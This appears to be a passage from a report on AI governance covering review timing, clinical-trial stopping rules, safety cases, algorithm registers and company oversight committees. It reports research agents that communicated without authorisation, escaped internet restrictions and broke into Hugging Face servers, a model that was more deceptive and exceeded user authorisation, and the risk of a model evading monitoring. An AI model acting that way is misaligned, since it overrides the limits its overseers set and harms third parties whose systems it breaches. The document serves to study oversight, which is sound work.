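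Material changes are the easiest to overlook. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project through the US Defense Department's planning rules for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance drifts. Under such rules, a retrained model may never go back to the people who approved the old one. A change can also be material when the model stays the same. At Cnaf, the number of checks affected how heavily they fell on single parents, so a decision to check more or fewer households deserves a review.

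Most organisations need to combine several ways of timing reviews. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and that they set conditions for halting work. Reviews at each lifecycle stage are a sensible basis. Organisations can also limit the computing power used or the time elapsed between reviews, and bring the next review forward when a threshold is reached or a material change or incident occurs.

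### How often to review

When reviews happen at fixed intervals, anyone can see when one is late. China's 2026 ethics rules use fixed intervals for follow-up reviews. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it must revise them sooner if further training or new integrations raise the risk. Whether six months is often enough depends on how fast the models improve.

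If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between reviews held six months apart. A committee that is willing to accept growth by a factor of at most *g* between reviews can space them at most *d* × log₂(*g*) months apart. For a limit of 1.5-fold and a doubling time of four months, that is 4 × 0.585, or about 2.3 months.

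| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Longest interval for 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0-fold | 1.8 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 months |
| 6.5 months | 1.9-fold | 3.8 months |

These doubling times come from work on "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for a 50% success rate at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for an 80% success rate.

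Those figures are a rough guide at best. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by spring 2026. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger, since one doubling may add little risk while the next may let a model complete an attack it could previously only begin. The trend also smooths over many models, whereas a single company's models improve in jumps, so a committee that meets quarterly may find nothing new or meet just after a big change.

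If reviews are slow, the interval between them must be even shorter. When tests take place a month before the committee decides, the evidence is a month old at the decision, and by the next decision its age is the interval plus a month. To keep growth within 1.5-fold over that period, the committee would have to meet every 1.3 months. In one finance organisation that Hadley and colleagues studied, complex models took up to a month to review. At that pace the committee would be reviewing almost constantly, which is a good reason to limit frequent reviews to the few models that could do serious harm.

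### How medicine decides when to stop a trial

The closest precedent for checkpoint reviews in AI is medicine's data monitoring committee, which has long reviewed large drug trials while they are under way. In these trials, some patients receive the drug and others a placebo, and usually neither they nor their doctors know which. The committee, made up of outside doctors and at least one statistician, does see the results by group. It meets at points set in advance and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. It sees the key results before the people running the trial do, whereas an AI committee usually sees them after the developers, who can decide how to present them.

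Checking a drug trial's results early, as well as at the end, raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If the drug does nothing and the committee looks once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it looks five times, after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five unrelated tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

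The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used remedy in 1979. Their stopping boundaries require very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one. The committee calculates *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, the boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

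| Look | Share of data | *z* needed to stop | Chance of such a result at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm over all five looks is again 5%. Committees treat the boundaries as guides, since they also have to weigh side effects and results from other trials.

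An AI committee should fix its review points and stopping rules in advance, as trial committees do, but it should not copy these trial boundaries for signs of danger. They suit a trial in which stopping too early could put a useless drug on the market, and they require the strongest evidence for stopping at the start. In AI development, a false alarm delays a safe model, but a missed danger may do far more damage. A hold also tends to waste the least early on, before the company has used most of the computing power.

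A committee can decide whether to hold a run by comparing the expected harm of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from letting a dangerous model continue and *F* the harm from holding a safe one. A hold is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that *p* must exceed *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 20 times *F*, the committee should hold the run if *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. No committee knows these numbers exactly, but writing down estimates would show where its members disagree.

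Medical committees already treat signs of harm differently from signs of benefit. In the 1980s, American doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. By spring 1989, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the trial stopped using both. Requiring as much proof of harm as of benefit would have kept patients on drugs that were probably killing them.

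False alarms still matter, because if every failed test meant a long stop, managers would soon look for ways around the committee. A harmless model that takes 20 separate tests for dangerous abilities, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A short hold and a second test would remove most false alarms but also let more dangers through. If each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, clearing every model that passes on the second attempt raises the share of missed dangers from 10% to as much as 19%. For the gravest risks, the committee should therefore find out why the model failed the first test before accepting a clean second result.

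Another limit of the comparison with medicine is that training changes the model between reviews. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so evidence about it accumulates, but a reassuring result from March may be weak evidence about the model in May. Unlike drugs, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The directive, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and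 the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, officials check that the design will let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that the project has a plan for testing. At the second, they check whether tests in realistic conditions showed that the weapon works and whether operators have the training they need. Lawyers review the weapon at both points. Some weapons are exempt, including certain systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

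The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite or withdraw it. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of a change.

These reviewers can refuse a project before anyone has spent much on it, a chance Cnaf's committee never had. The weak point is the long gap between the two reviews. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI models need constant retraining and redeployment to maintain their performance. The 2023 directive requires new testing when machine learning changes how a fielded weapon operates, but the senior officials may not see a weapon for years while its developers build it.

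More reviews would further delay an already slow department. CSIS describes two volunteer engineers who took only weeks to give a Ukrainian unit an AI tool for spotting camouflaged targets, while the department's software routinely takes years. This is a reason to make the reviews quick, and perhaps to require fewer of them for software that only helps people examine images. The case for quicker or fewer reviews is weaker for weapons that attack without further human action.

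### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

A review before release can come too late. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A committee that met only before releases would have had no reason to discuss the model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June 2026. The first sign of unauthorised communication between agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) dates from 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents' activity caused an outage in a company system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the system and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

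From 11 July, agents running those tests broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. The agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, although the company said customer data were unaffected. OpenAI locked away the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs.

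Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know the significance of the agents' earlier interactions, even though another team had seen some of them in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the company blamed a failure of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) as much as a failure of security.

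A checkpoint would probably have done the most good just before the tests restarted in early July. OpenAI had already interrupted them, so a committee would only have had to extend the delay. It could have asked every team for reports of unexpected behaviour and compared the May observations with the July outage. A committee might have missed the connection as the company did, though it looks obvious in hindsight, but someone would at least have been responsible for looking for it.

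Reviews at fixed intervals would not have been enough. The break-in began on 11 July, 60 days after the first sign on 12 May, but the 1.5-fold rule with a four-month doubling time allows 71 days between reviews. A review triggered by an incident would have come in time if the agents' use of the internet in May had counted as one.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, because testers try to elicit the model's most harmful behavior and may switch off some safeguards. Before such tests, reviewers therefore have to check whether the surrounding systems could contain a model that is more capable than expected. Formal risk assessments often start later. Those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, apply to models the company has released and only in some cases to internal ones.

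In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This resembles an interim analysis in a clinical trial, since the company used the smaller runs to decide on the larger one.

### Safety cases before training continues

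A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI, both for releasing a system and for developing it further.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. The company called that an aspiration and conceded that AI would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

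For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company. The journalist 卜 (Bu) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines divide the supporting argument into three parts. Developers show that training is unlikely to teach harmful behaviour, that the model can't get out of its isolated environment, and that monitoring would catch it in time if it tried. If each protection failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that conceals its intentions could both pass alignment tests and evade monitoring, so the real risk could be much higher. A committee should ask for evidence about such shared failures before it accepts the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

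The guidelines also require a dissent report. A team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If an alert goes unanswered for too long, training pauses automatically. Developers must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

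These rules are better than a review before release, and the dissent report is the best of them. A colleague who has to find faults can do so without seeming disloyal. But the dissenter still works for the company and has the same weaknesses as the engineer on an internal committee. Outside members could write some of the reports.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that arguments that list known risks one by one may leave some out. He also wants developers to treat attempted harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This would be valuable because a committee would then have a warning before anyone is harmed.

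Mowshowitz quotes a more basic complaint from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only once the developer can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. Few developers could give an absolute guarantee, but he is right to put the burden of proof on them. A safety case adds little if training continues whenever the committee finds it inconclusive.

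Events in September supported both the new rules and the older kind of review. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, which showed that the safeguards OpenAI had added in August still had gaps. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI found these problems in internal testing before release, where a traditional review would look for them.

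By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, safety depends more on alignment. A safety argument that was sound for research may therefore fail for internal use, even if the model hasn't changed.

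A safety case can also go out of date within a stage, as training makes the model more capable. The committee should make its approval expire when, for example, a measured ability rises 1.5-fold or ten weeks pass, whichever comes first. The run would then pause until the team had updated the case.

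## Registers of algorithms and models

An algorithm register records in one place which models exist, which version of each the committee approved, what has changed since, when each model is due for review and who is responsible for it. Without this record, the committee could miss that a ten-week approval has expired or that the team has changed the model since approval.

### Four kinds of register

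An internal inventory is an organisation's own list of its algorithms and models. It is the most useful kind of register for a committee because it can include failed tests, unfinished work and models that no outsider uses. Filing means entering an algorithm in an authority's register, and the authority may check the information or only store it. A public register lets anyone look up a system. A licence is permission to operate, which an authority can refuse or withdraw.

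Official names don't always match these categories. China calls its scheme filing, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes it as pre-market approval, because a company can't launch a product without completing it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to operate their most advanced models in the state without a current statement on file. The act gives the state no step at which to approve or reject a model, although this requirement resembles a licence. When a company tells its committee that a model is "registered", the committee should therefore ask whether anyone examined the model.

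### A sample entry

Suppose a retail chain uses a model to sort applications for warehouse jobs. Its entry in the company's inventory might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HR-014 |
| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, head of recruitment |
| Purpose | Rank applications so that recruiters read the strongest first; not for automatic rejection |
| Training data | 48,000 applications from 2021 to 2025, with the recruiters' decisions |
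| Version | 2.3, in use since 16 March 2026 |
| Risk class | High, because it affects access to jobs |
| Last review | 3 March 2026: go with conditions |
| Open conditions | Women's interview rate must stay at or above 80% of men's; data team to report by 1 December 2026 |
| Next review | 3 March 2027, or before a new version goes live |

The owner is a named person because it is hard to hold a whole department responsible. The committee can check the stated purpose to see when a team has found a new use for the model. If store managers began to use the ranking to decide promotions, for example, they would be relying on a model that nobody had reviewed for that use. The training data entry shows that the model learned from recruiters' past decisions and may repeat their preferences. The open condition uses a rule of thumb from American regulators, who look more closely at a hiring method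 when one group's success rate is below four-fifths of another's.

The committee's secretary can sort the inventory by its last few fields and bring a list of late reviews and overdue conditions to every meeting.

### When a retrained model keeps an old approval

In March, version 2.3 recommended 20% of men and 18% of women for interview, so the women's rate was 90% of the men's. In June, the data team retrains the model on recent applications and puts the new version, 2.4, into use because it predicts recruiters' decisions better. But version 2.4 recommends 21% of men and 15% of women, so the women's rate is now 71% of the men's, which breaks the committee's condition.

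If the inventory has one line per model, marked "approved", anyone who looks up HR-014 will think the committee accepted version 2.4. The rule that a new version needs a review doesn't help if the team regards retraining as maintenance, and the committee may not find out about the new version until the December report.

A series of small updates can do the same damage. Suppose each update lowers the women's rate by three percentage points relative to the men's, and the company requires a review after a change of more than five points. If the team compares each version with the one before, four updates take the figure from 90% to 78% without a review. If it compares each version with the last one the committee reviewed, the second update triggers a review at 84%.

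The best protection is to approve a specific version of a model rather than the model in general. The company can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the model's file changes, and set its servers to reject any file whose hash is not on the approved list. But a hash doesn't detect changes in how the model is used. The retailer could keep version 2.3 and interview half as many people, just as Cnaf can change whom its model affects by checking more households. Giving an agent access to the internet doesn't change its file either. The register entry should therefore also record cut-offs, tools and permissions, and any change to them should count as a new version.

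Official schemes differ on when a change requires a new or updated entry. In China, companies must report any change to their filed information within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues. The UK tells public bodies to update their records after a "substantive change", such as new training data or a move from a pilot to full use, but each body decides what is substantive, and the law sets no deadline. New York also lets large developers decide when a model is "substantially modified", but they must publish how they determine this and issue a new report before or when they deploy such a model. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a change affects a system's compliance or purpose and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment.

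If these schemes covered the hiring model, version 2.4 would probably need an update under the Chinese and British rules because of its new training data. Under the EU's rule, the retailer might avoid a new assessment if it had described regular retraining in advance. A committee needs something stricter than any of these rules, since even China's deadline lets a changed model run for two weeks before the authority hears about it. A sensible internal rule would give every change a new version number and require a quick test before the new version goes live. The committee would then review any version whose results differed too much from those of the last version it reviewed.

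Version numbers matter to outsiders as well. Without them, a reader could easily mistake the French rights ombudsman's criticism of Cnaf's 2018 model for criticism of its replacement, or dismiss the criticism as out of date even if the replacement has the same fault.

### What the official schemes cover

| Scheme | Who files, and when | Who sees it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm filing | Companies with public-facing AI services, before launch | Regulators see everything; the public sees a summary | A filing number, which the company needs to launch |
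| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, before sale or use; public bodies that use them | Mostly public | No approval, but authorities can investigate |
| UK transparency records | Central government and some other public bodies, with no deadline in law | Public | No penalty for failing to register |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, voluntarily | Public | Nothing automatic |
| US use-case inventories | Federal agencies, every year | Public | Nothing automatic |
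| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models, from January 2027 | The public sees a list of developers | Daily penalties for failing to file |

Of these six, only the EU database would list the retailer's hiring model, and only if the company used it in the EU. The British, Dutch and American schemes cover public bodies, New York's covers a few very large developers, and China's covers services that the public can use. For most models in private companies, the only register is the internal inventory.

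### China's algorithm filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began publishing approved filings in August 2022. The rules first covered algorithms that recommend content and were later extended to synthetic images, video and voices, and then to chatbots and other generative AI.

A company submits its business licence and proof that it employs the person responsible for the algorithm. It describes the algorithm and assesses its security on one of seven official templates, each for a different type of algorithm. It must also state which product uses the algorithm, how many people use that product each month and how it protects young people. For a large model, the company adds its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, then goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the regulator's local office.

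A company that skips filing may have to withdraw its service or pay a fine, and some app stores won't list a new app without a filing number. AI that has already been filed may also be exempt from the extra expert review in China's 2026 ethics rules, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*.

By November 2025 the register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had filed only one algorithm. The total is a poor measure of how much AI China has, partly because Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. Some important developers also have few entries. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. Readers could have learned from that entry that DeepSeek existed, but not that it would soon compete with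 the leading American developers.

The public sees only each algorithm's name, type, owner, product, purpose and number, in Word files that the regulator releases in batches. Officials see far more, but Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Outsiders cannot tell how often the regulator finds false statements in self-assessments.

### The EU database and its delay

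The EU database will list high-risk systems, including AI for hiring, education and access to public benefits. Providers must register a system before they sell it or put it into use, and public bodies must register that they use it. As passed in 2024, the AI Act also required providers to register any system in a listed area that they had decided was not high-risk. Others can use the entry to question that decision. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can read.

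These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed areas and moved the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, so it is too early to judge how complete the database will be.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), which looks at registers from a German perspective, notes that the act's definition of AI may exclude systems that follow fixed rules. A points system that decides who receives a benefit might therefore never appear in the database, though it can do as much harm as a trained model. The UK's scheme avoids this problem by covering "algorithmic tools" of any kind, and about a tenth of its entries are rule-based systems. An internal inventory should also cover every kind of algorithmic tool, or teams will argue that their systems aren't AI and needn't be listed.

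### Public-sector registers in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States

The British scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, started as a voluntary trial in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. It had fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly 80 in 2025. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) puts the number at 133 by mid-2026. Each record has a short summary and a longer part on how the tool works and what effects it has, and a senior official answers for its accuracy. The recorded tools range from a chatbot that answers civil servants' personnel questions to a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse.

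The Dutch register is voluntary but had 1,507 records, more than eleven times as many. It is still far from complete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems, only about 5% of which were in the register. Organisations may also leave out the systems that people most want to know about. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites research on the early city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which covered mostly uncontroversial uses and omitted welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

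American federal agencies had the most records, 3,611, which they publish under the government-wide memorandum M-25-21. Five agencies accounted for 58% of them, and NASA alone for almost 15%. NASA may have reported more thoroughly than others, so these shares can't show which agencies rely most on AI. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office audited 20 agencies' inventories from an earlier round and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15.

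### How much the registers leave out

A register can lack information because its form has no field for it or because the people filling in the form leave the field blank. Das and Guha measured both by comparing 8,368 records from national and international sources across 23 kinds of information, such as a system's purpose, its data and the role of human staff. Every source gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the US inventory had a field for how people can appeal. Only the US and Dutch registers had fields for risks, and only the US and French ones had fields for outside evaluation.

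The US inventory asked for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but agencies had filled in only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's asked for five and was 100% complete. The average American record therefore contained about 11 or 12 kinds of information (21 × 0.549), more than twice as many as an Argentine one. Completion rates alone can make a short form look better than a long one. But for a committee, the blanks in the American records may matter more than the total, because agencies often left several questions unanswered, including the one about appeals.

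The registers are weakest on systems that are still being planned, when a committee could do the most. Among records that gave a lifecycle stage, 49.5% described systems in operation and only 0.3% described systems at the planning stage. In the Dutch register, 91% were in operation. The American inventory covered earlier stages better, with 44.6% in development. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites a 2021 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which called for registration before deployment so that citizens could take part early. Registration at that point would equally allow expert committees to take part early.

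Estimating how many systems a register omits requires a second list. Suppose a company's inventory has 120 models, and a search of its cloud-computing bills finds 50, of which 40 are in the inventory. The inventory therefore includes 80% of the models the search found. If it includes the same share of all models, the company has about 150 (120 ÷ 0.8), and about 30 are missing from the inventory. The true number is probably higher, because some models, such as a formula in a manager's spreadsheet, are likely to be missing from both lists.

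Das and Guha similarly compared national registers with a European collection called Public Sector Tech Watch. Norway's register included 48 of the 65 Norwegian systems in the collection, or 74%. The Dutch register included 9 of 168 and the British one 6 of 135, both about 5%. The Dutch and British registers are not necessarily missing 95% of systems, because the lists have different rules about what to include and the researchers may have failed to match systems with different names. But anyone who relied on only the British register or only the European collection would miss most of the systems in the other.

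Many governments have no comparable list. An OECD survey that Das and Guha cite found that 35 of 36 governments used AI, while three had mandatory registers of those uses and ten had optional ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compared how well 24 countries track AI systems. Only six reached its top two grades, which require at least a publicly searchable register and some audits or inspections since 2024. Other countries may have registers that are closed to the public or that nobody inspects. The comparison relies on public documents and counts an arrangement as absent if the researchers found no evidence of it, so it may understate what some countries do.

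### New York registers developers

From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require a statement from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state has opened a portal for these statements, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that registration would begin in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

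The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason to file than the daily penalty. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for later ones, and on 17 November announced a unit to enforce AI law. When The Paypers' article appeared, a state spokesperson had declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would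 work.

### A register of frontier models

New York's register will list large developers but not their models. A developer separately publishes a report when it deploys a new model, and every three months it sends the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Under the law, a model is deployed only if outsiders can use it, so the OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face breach would have needed no public report. A quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the break-in.

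A register of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, would fill this gap. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries for large AI models, so that governments could learn about the technology before deciding how to regulate it. To support reviews during development, the developer would need to register a model before training starts. The entry would state how much computing power the developer plans to use, what abilities it expects the model to have, how it will isolate the model and who can stop the run. The developer would update the entry before internal use, release and retirement.

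Each entry should also name the model that the new one is derived from. New York's law, for example, counts later training towards its limit. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the limit only in the second stage. If a register recorded the two stages as unrelated projects, neither entry would show that the model had crossed the limit.

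The official register would also help an internal committee, because an external auditor could compare it with the committee's minutes and find any large run that management had started without a review.

### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

A register can show different readers different parts of an entry, so that competitors don't see commercially valuable details such as the amount of computing power, the sources of data and the date of a planned release. China already does this. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe, as far as secrecy allows, what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An internal committee should see the full entry, since its members have signed confidentiality agreements.

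Claims of secrecy also deserve some scepticism. Cnaf, for example, eventually published its current code despite having argued that this would help fraudsters.

The security objection is harder to answer, because a central list of the most capable models, with their weaknesses and safeguards, would attract spies and criminals. Restricting access helps, and New York's law requires it for reports on internal use, but governments lose secrets too. The safest course is to leave the most dangerous details out of the register. A regulator needs to know that a model exists, what it can do and who is responsible for it, but rarely needs the model itself or a plan of the company's defences. Inspectors can read such plans on the company's premises.

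Critics also say that registers produce paperwork without scrutiny. Pi and colleagues cite researchers who call some registers "transparency theater", and others who warn that openness can create unwarranted trust in a system. The blank fields in the American inventories and the missing Dutch systems support the criticism. A register may even do harm if managers treat an entry as proof that someone has checked the model.

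This is a good argument against registers that nobody reads, but checking a register need not take much work. If 10% of a large register's entries contain a serious error, an auditor who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). New York plans some outside scrutiny of companies' safety frameworks, but not of its register. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks, and a similar law in Illinois requires independent audits, according to The Paypers.

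Inside a company, the committee can require a model to have a current register entry before it gets computing power for its next training run or access to customer data. Teams would then have a reason to keep their entries up to date, and the committee would spend less time looking for unreported models.

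## Committees inside AI companies and their power to stop work

A committee can deny computing power to an unregistered model only if the company has given it that authority. At the leading AI developers, some reviewers can only advise, and the few who can block a release can do so only in certain cases.

### Four degrees of power

Advice is the weakest power, because the decision-maker can ignore it without responding. A duty to respond, often called "comply or explain", requires the decision-maker to follow a recommendation or give written reasons for refusing. A hold delays a step until the project meets stated conditions, and a veto forbids the step.

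| Power | If management disagrees | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It can go ahead and say nothing | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Duty to respond | It can go ahead but must answer | The writer of a dissent report under OpenAI's training guidelines |
| Hold | It has to wait | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for releases |
| Veto | It can't go ahead | Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that rivals already create |

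In a fast-moving industry, a hold can have much the same effect as a veto. Suppose a company replaces its best model every four months. A two-month hold halves the model's time as the company's best, and after a four-month hold its successor is ready, so there is little reason to release it. A committee that sets the conditions for lifting a hold and also judges whether the project has met them could therefore stop a model without a formal veto. Managers know this and may resist a long hold almost as hard as a veto.

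A committee's power also depends on what happens when it does nothing. If its members can delay a release, the release goes ahead unless they act in time, whereas a rule requiring their approval holds the release until they give it. Requiring approval is much safer when the members are part-time directors with other jobs.

### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group draws its members from several departments and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to an update on the company's safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Under the first version of the company's safety framework, from 2023, the leadership also appointed the members for a year at a time, which made them dependent on the people they advised.

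The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the group to review every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones. The group must also review a significant change to an existing model if the change makes earlier reports out of date. In doubtful cases, the group decides whether the framework covers a model, so a team can't escape review by calling its update minor. This is one of the few decisions the group can make alone.

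Suppose a new model does well on automated hacking tests. The testers send the group a capabilities report with the scores and anything that might make them misleading. If the scores are below marks OpenAI set in advance, the group can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. If they are higher, the group can decide that the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", in which outside experts might try to use the model for attacks. The group also receives a safeguards report on how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

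The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. The listed options do not include cancelling the model, and under the framework the group should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership makes the final decision.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary. An employee could therefore find out that the leadership had overruled the group, but the public probably couldn't. OpenAI could fix this by stating in each release document whether the leadership followed the recommendation and, if not, why.

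OpenAI was revising the framework for much of late 2026. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 version, so OpenAI was judging the model by rules it already considered out of date.

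The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more power than the advisory group: it can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns* lists its members as of September 2024, when it became an independent body: Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

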